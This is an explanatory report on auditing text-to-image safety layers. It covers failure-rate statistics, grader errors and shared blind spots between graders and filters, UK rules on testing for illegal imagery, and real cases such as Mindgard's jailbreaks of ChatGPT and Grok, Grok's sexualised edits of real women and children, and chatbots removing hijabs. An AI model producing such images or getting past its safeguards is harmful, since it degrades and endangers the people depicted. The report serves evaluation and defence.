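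share of prompts that fail = 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*

If *q* is 10%, the failure rate is 10% with one picture per prompt, 19% with two and 41% with five. T2I-RiskyPrompt counts a prompt as a failure if either of two pictures is harmful, and ART does so if any of five is. OpenAI's Images 2.0 test counted individual pictures. Each rule is valid, but their percentages are not comparable. For a product that shows four pictures at a time, the most useful figure is probably the chance that at least one is harmful.

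Graders also differ in how readily they classify a picture as harmful. ART counted a picture as harmful if any one of its six detectors flagged it, whereas OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements from one model. Li and colleagues trained T2ISafety's grader on 68,000 pictures. Two people labelled each picture, and a third joined if they disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues instead gave their grader the list of harmful details for each prompt and asked whether the picture contained them. With this help, a fairly small model was 91.8% accurate. The method depends on someone having foreseen the problem, however. If a request for drug-related imagery produced a racist caricature with no drugs in it, the grader could mark the picture safe. (How much graders' mistakes distort results is a question for any audit, whichever method it uses.)

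### 7. Trace each failure to the layers that missed it

If a harmful image reaches the user, every layer failed to stop it, but the layers may have failed for different reasons. For each failure, the developer can compare each layer's input with its decision. The cases below are invented.

| Failure | What the record shows | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Poster mocking a coworker | The chat model's rewrite left out the word "coworker", and the output filter saw only the picture | Give the output filter the original request |
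| Child at a roulette table | Separate checks passed the uploaded photograph and the text | Check the upload and the text together |
| Bloody picture from a harmless request | The output filter's score was just below its threshold | Lower the threshold for gore, or retrain the generator |
| Extremist recruitment poster | Both filters recognised the subject but applied an old policy | Update the policy in both filters |

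The record can also show that a layer never ran. A filter that crashed or received an empty image needs an engineering fix, and more training would not help.

### 8. Repair the system and rerun everything

After repairing one layer, the developer needs to rerun the whole set of test requests, including the permitted ones, because the repair can make other layers less effective or block permitted requests, as GPT-4o's chat-model refusals did. The developer also needs to add new requests that nobody used while designing the repair.

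#### An expert test that changed the safeguards

A finding from OpenAI's biological test of Images 2.0 led to a repair. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track AI abilities that could cause severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI saw no evidence of meaningful risk in the last two areas, because image models cannot write and run code in a way that would allow large-scale cyberattacks or self-improvement.

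Biology was different because a clear, accurate diagram can teach a novice something dangerous. An ordinary grader can recognise a laboratory in a picture but may not know whether the instructions would work. Only a bioweapons expert recognised that a few of the pictures could help a novice.

OpenAI then set its safeguards as if the model had reached the framework's "high" level of biological capability, and wrote a separate biological policy for images. Generation stops if the safety monitor flags any picture, including one the user uploaded for editing.

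The 772 pictures OpenAI used to test the monitor fell into this risk category. Measuring precision also requires permitted pictures that the monitor might wrongly flag, such as ordinary biology diagrams, but OpenAI does not describe any. It also does not report a second round in which the expert examined whatever still got through.

### Material that is illegal to make

Auditors normally count the forbidden images a system generates, but generating child sexual abuse material can be a crime. UK law bans making, possessing or distributing such images, including AI-generated ones, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

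The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) stated that the law blocked companies from testing whether an AI model could produce this material, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. The same applied to extreme pornography and nonconsensual intimate images. As a result, the Home Office wrote, developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a repair had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) similarly stated that testers could commit an offence if a test accidentally produced a criminal image.

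#### What testers can do instead

Testers can check some safeguards using lawful material. OpenAI says that its child-safety red teaming for GPT-4o followed recommendations from Thorn. It also used pictures of adults and children to test the classifier that blocks edits to photographs of children, so no one had to make an abusive image. The classifier sorts uploads into those with no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child, and puts pictures showing both an adult and a child in the child group.

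A developer could also run forbidden requests through the prompt filter with the generator disconnected. The developer could separately test whether the generator draws ordinary pictures of children and whether it draws adult nudity. If it does both, it may be able to combine them.

None of these tests measures how often the whole system would produce and show abuse material. They also cannot measure how often the prompt and output filters would both miss the same case, because that would require generating harmful pictures. A developer may therefore know much less about how its layers work together against one of the gravest harms than against cartoon violence.

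#### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* offers a way round this problem. Under it, the Secretary of State can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against certain criminal charges. The testing may investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. The offences covered include making indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults.

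The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and make breaches punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, but it does not vote on individual testers. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), the government also planned a group to help protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing.

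Ministers have had the power to make these regulations since June 29, 2026. No one has a defence under this power until ministers have made the regulations and authorised a tester, and it is unclear whether they have done either. A separate new offence of making or possessing an image generator designed for child sexual abuse material had not come into force by late August.

Section 111 allows testing but does not require it, so a developer that never applies for authorisation can still release an image generator without testing it for child sex abuse imagery. When the government proposed the change, some campaigners argued that more needed to be done, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

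## How far can a good test result be trusted?

With Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 generators, 1.09% of adversarial test prompts led to a harmful picture being shown. This estimate could be wrong because the sample was small, the prompts were unusual or the grader made mistakes. Even if it is right, a user who keeps trying has a much higher chance of getting a harmful picture.

### Zero failures in a small sample

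The best result in the Images 2.5 table is for extremism, where neither generator led to a harmful picture. OpenAI does not publish the number of prompts in that category. As noted earlier, the percentages fit a sample of just 39, but they would also fit a sample of 78.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 39 independent prompts all pass is (1 − *p*)³⁹. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

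(1 − *p*)³⁹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 7.4%

A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the sample size, gives a limit of 7.7%. The true rate for extremism could therefore be more than twice the worst result in the table, 3.27% for wrongdoing with the other generator, Flare, even though the measured rate was 0.00%. With 78 prompts, the limit would be 3.8%.

The apparent improvement on extremism since Images 2.0, from 2.56% to zero, comes from a single prompt if the sample was 39. OpenAI compared the versions with an exact McNemar test, which needs at least six prompts with different results, all favouring the same version, to reach the usual 5% threshold, so even a perfect successor could not have shown a significant improvement. A test this small could also easily miss a real decline, which makes OpenAI's statement that the minor regressions are not statistically significant only weak reassurance.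 Failures on wrongdoing seem to have risen from 6 to 7 with Sunburst and 8 with Flare.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 prompts without a failure. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million, nearly a thousand times as many as OpenAI used in its April test.

### Two failure rates for the same product

In April 2026, OpenAI found that 27 of 3,112 pictures from Images 2.0 in instant mode were harmful and got past both filters, a rate of 0.87%. In September, it reported a rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0. The 95% interval for the April rate is about 0.6% to 1.3%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

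The prompts may have changed. OpenAI designed both sets to provoke violations but does not report how much they overlap. The September results for Images 2.0 ranged from 0.36% for hate to 2.56% for extremism, so a different mix of categories would change the average. Giving all nine categories equal weight, for example, would raise it from 1.64% to 1.84%.

The grading may also have changed. In April, a model judged each picture ten times, but the September card does not describe the grader. The April rate is a share of generated pictures, with each filter's decision measured separately, whereas the September rate is a share of prompts, based on what the user would finally see.

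Finally, OpenAI writes that it has continuously improved its safety classifier and policies, so the September baseline may have used different filters. The card also does not specify whether Images 2.0 ran in instant or thinking mode.

Judging by the published figures, most of the increase seems to come from the filters missing a larger share of harmful pictures. In April, 22.0% of the pictures were harmful before filtering, and the filters missed 3.9% of those. In September, the system either blocked the request or showed a harmful picture for 24.7% of prompts, and it showed a harmful picture in 6.6% of those cases. The comparison is rough, because some of the requests blocked in September might have produced harmless pictures.

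A test on different kinds of harm can give a very different result. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators with 669 requests for pictures that could help someone cause harm, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate, at only 5.38%. Of its pictures that the researchers assessed, 94.62% scored above 4 out of 5 for how fully they carried out the harmful request. The researchers used their own definition of harm, so these figures don't measure how often the model violated OpenAI's policies. They do show that a failure rate near 1% on the developer's test set reveals little about requests outside it.

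### What happens after 50 tries

If each adversarial request has a 1.09% chance of producing a harmful picture, the chance of getting at least one in 50 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.0109)⁵⁰ ≈ 42%

This assumes that the user draws each request at random from a mix like OpenAI's, that the results are independent, that the user learns nothing from earlier attempts, and that OpenAI does not suspend the account. The results are not independent if some requests are much more likely than others to produce harmful pictures. The invented cases below all have the same average failure rate.

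| How failures are spread | Harmful picture after repeating one random request 50 times | Harmful picture after 50 different random requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every request fails 1.09% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| One request in ten fails 10.9% of the time, and the rest never fail | 10% | 42% |
| 1.09% of requests always fail, and the rest never fail | 1% | 42% |

In the last case, repeating a random request is almost useless, but a user who finds one that works can get as many harmful pictures as they like.

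Real generators do show this kind of clustering. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) generated ten pictures per prompt with external safeguards switched off. On 30 unsafe prompts translated into Chinese, 18.3% of the pictures from the generator Janus were unsafe. Janus produced no unsafe pictures for about a quarter or more of the prompts, but 60% of its pictures for the worst prompt were unsafe. If every prompt had carried the same 18.3% risk, we would expect only about 13% of them to produce ten safe pictures.

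A developer can show whether failures cluster on a few prompts by publishing two rates: the share of all pictures that are unsafe, and the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe picture in a fixed number of attempts. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines both. If the second rate is barely higher than the first, the same few prompts account for most of the failures.

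Errors in the other assumptions can make the 42% figure too low or too high. A user who rewords requests after each refusal may do much better, while one whose account OpenAI suspends after ten attempts will do worse.

### How the grader's mistakes change the result

A grader can miss harmful pictures or raise false alarms about harmless ones. If θ is the true failure rate, *r* is the grader's recall and *f* is the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly calls harmful, then

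reported rate = θ*r* + (1 − θ)*f*

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both kinds of error on a sample that people have labelled, then correcting the result:

θ = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The table applies this to a reported rate of 1.09%, using invented error rates.

| Grader's recall | Grader's false-alarm rate | True failure rate |
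|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 1.09% |
| 60% | 0% | 1.82% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.66% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.10% |

As with filters, even a tiny false-alarm rate matters a lot when harmful pictures are rare. In the last row, about nine in ten reported failures are false alarms.

#### How well graders agree with people

In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini judged whether pictures followed a user's list of banned and allowed content. It matched the majority view of three experts in 84.2% of 120 cases and was slightly stricter than they were. The paper calls this strictness desirable for safety evaluation, but in a test of rare failures it would make the system look worse than it is.

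Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores of three AI graders on a five-point scale. On 300 pictures, the rank correlations between these averages and human ratings were between 0.89 and 0.94, depending on what the graders were scoring. This is good evidence that the graders could rank pictures correctly from less to more harmful. It is weaker evidence that they could find a few violations among thousands of harmless pictures, because the researchers chose the 300 pictures to cover the whole range of scores.

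A grader that agreed with people on 90% of pictures would still be wrong on 10%, about nine times the failure rate reported for Images 2.5. A useless grader can also have high overall agreement. If 1% of pictures are harmful, a grader that calls every picture harmless will agree with people 99% of the time.

Different graders can also give very different failure rates for the same pictures. On the 1,000 disputed pictures described earlier, Rastogi and colleagues found that raters trained in safety policy called 24% unsafe, while two automatic classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard, flagged 25% and 34%. All three called a picture unsafe in only 9% of cases, but at least one did in 49%. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pictures.

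#### Checking the grader

A small check may not be enough to measure a grader's false-alarm rate. Zhu and colleagues' best detector caught 90.8% of harmful pictures and wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless ones. By the same calculation as for extremism, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A grader with that rate would flag more than 1.09% of pictures as harmful even if none were.

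A developer can catch false alarms by having people review every picture the grader calls harmful, which is manageable when there are only 27. Finding the harmful pictures the grader missed takes more work. If people review 300 of the pictures it passed and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the passed pictures could still be harmful, which could be enough to double the failure rate.

Comparisons between two versions can also mislead, because the grader may judge one version's pictures more accurately than the other's. Suppose both versions truly fail 2% of the time and the grader raises no false alarms. If it catches 90% of the old version's failures but only 60% of the new one's, the reported failure rate will fall from 1.8% to 1.2%, and the new version will wrongly look a third safer.

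In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar problem when language models graded answers to biology questions. For one grader, recall minus the false-alarm rate was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident ranking that put the less accurate model higher. Fiedler recommends checking the grader separately on each model. For image systems, that means having people label a sample of outputs from every generator being compared.

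### When the grader resembles the filter

A grader that makes the same mistakes as the output filter will miss the failures the test is meant to find. Suppose the generator produces 1,000 harmful pictures, and the filter and the grader both recognise the same 900. The other 100 get past the filter, but the grader marks them as safe, so the test records no failures.

| Grader's mistakes | Filter's misses that the grader recognises | Filter's measured miss rate |
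|---|---:|---:|
| Independent of the filter's | 90 of 100 | 10% |
| Partly the same | 50 of 100 | 5.6% |
| Exactly the same | 0 of 100 | 0% |

The filter's true miss rate is 10% in every row. The measured rate is the number of filter misses that the grader recognised, divided by the 900 pictures it recognised in total. In the last row, the measured rate is 0% because the grader recognised none of the filter's misses.

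The April test of Images 2.0 counted 685 pictures as harmful based on a grader's judgements, so any harmful pictures that the grader missed were left out of the filters' results. The grader and the safety reasoning model that acts as the output filter may miss the same pictures, but OpenAI does not identify the grader or report how similar the two are. Combining ten judgements from the same grader reduces random mistakes, but if the grader misapplies a rule, it may make the same mistake all ten times.

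Research on language models gives good reason to expect shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable.

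Using another company's model as the grader may help only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but both models in a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time compared with 9.8%). With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

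These studies used text, so the size of the effect on image graders is unknown. People should therefore check some of the pictures that both the filter and the grader passed, since another AI grader may have the same blind spots.

### Fixed tests and determined users

A fixed test uses the same prompts every time, whereas in an adaptive test, people or programs change their prompts based on how the system responds. *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, found weaknesses shared by prompt filters, concept erasure and image filters.

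A fixed test can miss a shared weakness of this kind. Suppose the weakness affects 1 in 10,000 of the requests from which a developer draws its test set. A random set of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including one of them, and one failure would raise the measured failure rate by just 0.03 percentage points. But an adaptive user can search for the weakness.

Fixed tests also become less informative as developers use them to make repairs. If a developer adjusts a filter until it blocks 20 known failures, the score will improve even if the filter still misses similar requests. OpenAI acknowledges that its Images 2.5 findings apply to a fixed test set and to the configurations it evaluated.

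Even so, fixed tests are useful for checking whether a new version is worse than the last one. Suppose an old version fails on 30 of 2,000 prompts and a new one on 18, with 15 failures in common. The new version has fixed 15 failures and introduced 3, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (*p* = 0.008). The same totals would not have been statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.08) if each version had been tested on a different random set of 2,000 prompts.

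Fixed tests also make comparisons between products fairer, because every system receives the same requests. The result of an adaptive test depends on the testers' skill and time, so a product can look safer because it had weaker testers. Developers need both kinds of test. They should also withhold some prompts from the staff who repair the system, and report how much effort went into adaptive testing.

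### What developers should publish

Most of the uncertainty described above would be easier to assess if developers published more of the data they already collect.

| What to publish | What readers could learn |
|---|---|
| The number of prompts and each outcome, by category | How uncertain each rate is, including the zeros |
| How many harmful pictures each filter caught, and how many they both missed | Each filter's recall and how much their mistakes overlap |
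| False refusals on a set of permitted requests | What the protection costs ordinary users |
| Failure rates per picture and per prompt, with the number of attempts | Whether a few prompts cause most of the failures |
| The grader's recall and false-alarm rate for each generator, checked by people | Whether grading mistakes could explain the result |
| 95% intervals that include uncertainty about the grader | How much confidence to place in small differences |
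| Versions, modes, filter settings and policy date | Whether two results describe the same system |

Readers can calculate an interval of 0.6% to 1.3% from the counts that OpenAI published for Images 2.0. For Images 2.5, OpenAI left out even the number of prompts. Adding it would take almost no effort, because the company needed it to calculate the percentages.

A developer might reasonably keep exact filter thresholds private, since publishing them could help someone find requests that just get through. It could still share them with outside evaluators. Publishing counts by category is much less risky, because knowing that 7 of 245 requests about wrongdoing succeeded does not tell anyone how those requests were worded.

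## What have failures in released products shown?

Once a product is public, security firms, journalists and ordinary users send it requests that its developer never tried. Some of the harmful pictures they get break the developer's policy, but the policy allows others or does not clearly cover them.

### Violent pictures from ChatGPT

In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had used an instruction that looked harmless to get ChatGPT to produce violent and sexual pictures. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), some pictures showed people covered in blood or in captivity, and ChatGPT had added grim titles. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was most alarmed that the instruction had not asked for such content.

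OpenAI's terms forbid erotica and extremely gory images, so the system failed to enforce an existing rule. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) points out that OpenAI's documentation describes checks before and after image generation, and that neither stopped Mindgard's request. The prompt filter had little to detect, because the words did not name the harm. The output filter's failure is harder to explain, since blood and sexual violence are visible in a finished picture.

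The generator also added the violence without anyone requesting it. Jim Nightingale, a researcher at Mindgard, thinks this reflects the training data, and wrote that a dead woman in one picture must be based on one or more real women. He may be right, but the picture does not prove it. Friedrich and colleagues' cleanest generator, trained only on pictures that four classifiers had labelled safe, still produced unsafe pictures.

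OpenAI responded that it had added protections against such requests and already had several layers in place, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. The researchers replied that small changes to the instruction could still produce disturbing pictures. They also said they could still make nude pictures of real people, a problem OpenAI said it had solved.

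That second dispute began earlier in the year. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports that on January 1 the company found a way to make sexualised pictures of real and invented people, that it told OpenAI on January 28, and that it published the finding on February 19. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard changed its request slightly and still got concerning pictures, according to Malwarebytes. Mindgard reported the violent pictures in May. It had apparently received no reply by June 22, when it published its own account, although OpenAI did answer the BBC.

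Mindgard sells security testing, so an alarming discovery is good publicity for it. But the BBC reviewed examples of the pictures, which is good evidence that the problem was real. It is much less clear what went wrong inside the system. The output filter may have scored the pictures just below its threshold, classified them as permitted fiction, or never received them, and each fault would need a different repair. IBTimes UK attributes the examples to GPT-5.4, but that is a chat model, and its name does not identify the image generator or the filters.

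#### The same weakness in Grok

In July, Mindgard told Axios that a similar instruction worked on Grok, the chatbot on X developed by xAI (which Axios calls SpaceXAI). Mindgard supplied a video of the instruction working, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, Axios, 2026). Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

Both accounts could be accurate, since an instruction that rarely works may fail many times in a row. The company could also have fixed the problem between the two tests. It did not respond to Axios.

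### Nudity from newer models

In October 2026, Ars Technica reported that researchers could fairly consistently get recent OpenAI and Google image models to produce nude pictures that the companies' safeguards would normally block, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). Neither company had yet said what it would do about the problem.

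In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, its filters had done better on sexual content than on almost any other subject. But those tests used a fixed set of prompts, while the researchers searched for requests on which the safeguards fail.

Readers can't work out a failure rate from "fairly consistently." To judge how serious the weakness is, they would need to know how many attempts the researchers made, and whether the researchers could produce nude pictures of real people as well as invented ones, because a nude picture of an invented adult may break a company's rules without humiliating anyone.

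### Sexualised pictures of real people on X

The largest of these cases began in late December 2025, when X introduced an "edit image" button that let people use Grok to alter pictures on the network. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on January 3 that users had complained of others using it to undress women and children in photographs. This misuse took no elaborate search for a weakness. Grok's account posted that the company had found "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them, but because Grok is a chatbot, the post is weaker evidence of what the company believed than a signed statement would be.

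The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or around 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that showed children, according to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*. AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, collected 20,000 images made with Grok. Malwarebytes reports that 53% were explicit, and that 81% of the explicit images showed women and 2% showed people under 18.

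One group estimated that about 0.8% of sexualised or explicit images showed children, and the other estimated about 2%. The groups may have used different definitions and samples, and age is hard to judge from a picture. Even the lower share amounts to thousands of images of children in less than two weeks.

#### What changed

X restricted the editing feature on January 14 but kept the tool available to paying users, according to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*. A subscription fee reduces the number of users and may make them easier to identify, but it does not change what the generator will produce. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), X also said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis.

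Reuters reporters tested Grok twice. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, which began five days after the reporters first asked for comment. Malwarebytes notes Grok did so even when the reporters said the people pictured had not consented. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. X and xAI did not answer questions about what they had changed.

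AI Forensics sent material to French regulators, who could examine it for child sexual abuse imagery under the EU's Digital Services Act. A lawsuit claiming that Grok had created sexual deepfakes of children was still under way in July 2026, according to Axios.

#### Did the layers fail, or did the policy allow it?

A useful test is to imagine that every layer enforced the company's policy perfectly. If a picture would still have reached the user, the policy is the problem, and a more accurate filter would not help.

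Much of the Grok case looks like a policy choice. When the Reuters reporters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined to produce any images, so the technology to refuse such requests existed. The requests were also easy to recognise as harmful, because a prompt that says someone has not consented gives a prompt filter or chat model plain evidence of the harm.

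Grok had also been more permissive for some time. The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* reported that Grok drew Taylor Swift and Kamala Harris in lingerie when only paying subscribers of X could use its image generator. ChatGPT rejected such requests under its rules. Axios reported that Grok's terms of service still included a warning in 2026 that suggestive requests could lead to sexual or violent output. The company had therefore accepted some such output in advance.

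If the post about lapses in safeguards was accurate, though, Grok's safety layers had failed to enforce some of the company's rules. This is the more likely explanation for the pictures of children, because it is hard to believe that any major company intended its product to make them. For the pictures of adults in underwear or bikinis, the evidence for a permissive policy is stronger. Grok did not produce full nudity in the Reuters tests, but the reporters did not request it, so those tests cannot show whether the company prohibited it.

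The product's design made the harm worse because X put the source photographs, the editing button and the audience in one place. A person using an ordinary image generator to edit a stranger's photograph has to save the photograph, upload it and then find somewhere to post the result. A developer could have reduced the harm without changing the generator, for example by letting users edit only photographs they had posted themselves.

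### An edit that may break no rule

The Guardian's US operation tested a different kind of edit in October 2026, using AI-generated portraits. Young (2026), in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, gives the results:

| Requested edit | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a woman's hijab | Complied | Complied | Refused, then complied after a reworded request |
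| Remove a Sikh man's turban | Complied | – | Refused, then complied after a reworded request |
| Remove a nun's habit | Complied | – | Complied |
| Remove a woman's dress | Refused | Refused | – |

Anthropic's Claude, which had no image-editing feature, replied that it would not remove a real woman's hijab even if it could. All four companies declined to comment.

The newspaper ran the tests after Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. It is unclear who altered it or with what software. X users had already used Grok to remove head coverings from photographs of real women. One such picture had more than 700,000 views, according to Reader Supported News' *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*.

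ChatGPT explained the difference by saying that removing a dress would expose the person's body, whereas a hijab is a head covering. It later agreed that exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab could seriously violate her privacy or religious practice. Grok called removing the hijab a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". These replies are poor evidence of how the safeguards work, because a chat model can produce a plausible reason for a decision that a separate filter made. But they are consistent with the results, in which both systems refused edits that would show nudity.

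Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US thinktank, told the Guardian that such edits might not break platforms' rules but were still harmful. The thinktank had studied 1,326 posts of AI-generated imagery in India and found that sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions. This is evidence of an audience for pictures that degrade Muslim women, but it does not measure how often people use chatbots to remove hijabs.

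Banning the edit altogether would prevent a woman from seeing her own portrait with a different head covering or none, and a costume designer from trying several versions of a character. It would also require the system to decide which scarves are religious. A narrower rule could forbid the edit only for real people who have not agreed to it, but an image does not show whether its subject agreed, and the system may not know whether the subject is real. Gemini's first refusal cited the lack of permission from a real person, although the woman in the portrait was not real.

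Judged by that stated reason, Gemini's later compliance was an enforcement failure, because the reworded request still had no one's permission. ChatGPT and Grok may have followed their rules. An audit of their pictures against a nudity policy would find no failures, and improving the filters' recall would not block them. The companies would first have to decide whether removing religious clothing is a harm they want to prevent.

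### What a single failure can establish

A harmful picture from a released product proves that there was a way past its safety layers when it was tested, but not how common such pictures are. Suppose two security firms each publish one shocking picture, which took one firm 2 attempts and the other 2,000. Their success rates are 50% and 0.05%, but the headlines could be the same. News reports also favour successful attempts, since few editors would run a story about a product that refused every harmful request.

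Such a report is also weak evidence that one product is less safe than another. The UK's AI safety institute has found ways past the safeguards of every AI system it tested, according to TechCentral.ie. If every product's safeguards can be bypassed, a company can attract bad publicity just because researchers examined its product first. The Reuters comparison is more informative because the reporters gave four chatbots nearly the same prompts.

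Researchers could estimate the scale of the Grok case because so many of the pictures were public that they could collect thousands without the company's help. Most ChatGPT pictures appear in private conversations, so only OpenAI could make a similar count. Public counts can therefore make a public platform look worse than a private service with the same failure rate. They can also miss pictures that people never post.

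Individual cases can show how severe a failure is, which a residual failure rate does not measure. Mindgard's examples also show that a user may see graphic violence without asking for it. The similar result on Grok suggests that safeguards built by different companies can share a weakness, although Mindgard did not publish enough attempts to measure how much their weaknesses overlap.

### Finding and repairing failures after release

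An audit before release tests a fixed number of requests, but users of a popular product send new ones every day. Operators learn of new failures from their own monitoring, users' complaints and outside researchers, as OpenAI did from Mindgard.

#### Looking for what the filters missed

An operator can easily count the pictures that an output filter blocks, and a sudden rise in that number may reveal a new kind of abuse. Harmful pictures that the filter misses are harder to find, especially if the monitoring has the same blind spots.

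People can check a random sample instead, but finding rare failures requires a large one. If 1 picture in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who examines 1,000 a day will find one about every ten days, while a service as large as OpenAI's would make 400,000 a week. Reviewers will find more if they concentrate on pictures that scored just below the threshold, repeated requests after a refusal, and instructions that suddenly become popular. A random sample is still useful because it can reveal failures that these signals miss. Both methods reduce privacy, since staff may see pictures that users thought were private.

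#### Limiting the damage first

The quickest response is often to block the reported wording or switch off the affected feature while engineers look for the cause. Speed matters when many people exploit the same weakness. If Grok produced sexualised images at a steady rate during the 11 days covered by the estimate above, restricting the feature a week earlier would have prevented about 1.9 million of them.

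Blocking one wording of a request can leave the underlying weakness in place. Mindgard claims that altered requests still worked after OpenAI's fixes in February and June. That is consistent with the fixes being too narrow, although OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm this. The invented results below show why an operator should test variations of a reported request as well as the original.

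| Repair | Does the reported request still work? | Harmful pictures from 200 variations | New refusals among 1,000 permitted requests |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Yes | 60 | 0 |
| Block the exact wording | No | 59 | 0 |
| Block similar wording | No | 12 | 25 |
| Retrain the output filter on gore | No | 6 | 8 |

An operator who reran only the reported request would judge all three repairs equally successful. Testing variations of the request shows that the first repair did almost nothing, and testing permitted requests shows that the second substantially interferes with them. In this example, retraining the output filter works best because the pictures have more in common than the words do. For a poster that mocks a coworker, the words could have more in common than the pictures, so retraining the output filter might not work best.

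#### Retesting the whole chain

After each repair, the operator needs to rerun the full pre-release audit. It should add the reported request and some of its variations to the audit, and withhold other variations from the engineers who make the repair.

Testing also needs to continue from one version to the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card describes the core safeguards as having the same foundations as those for Images 1.5, with some additions. OpenAI describes the Images 2.5 safeguards as a similar extension of those for 2.0. Reusing the foundations can preserve earlier fixes, but it can also carry an undiscovered weakness into each new product. A new generator may also reopen an old vulnerability because it can draw something the previous one could not.

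#### Acting on accounts

Suspending an account can stop someone who keeps searching for a way past the filters. It makes most sense when the requests show a clear purpose, such as repeated attempts to undress the same person. Someone who copied a popular, harmless-looking instruction and received a picture of a murder would not deserve a suspension.

Acting against a user's account does little for the person in a picture that others have already copied. A social network can also remove the post and use digital fingerprints to find copies on its own service. Once copies are on other sites, the person shown may have to report them to each site separately. Malwarebytes directs victims to the platforms' own reporting channels, to the Take It Down service in the United States and to the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK.
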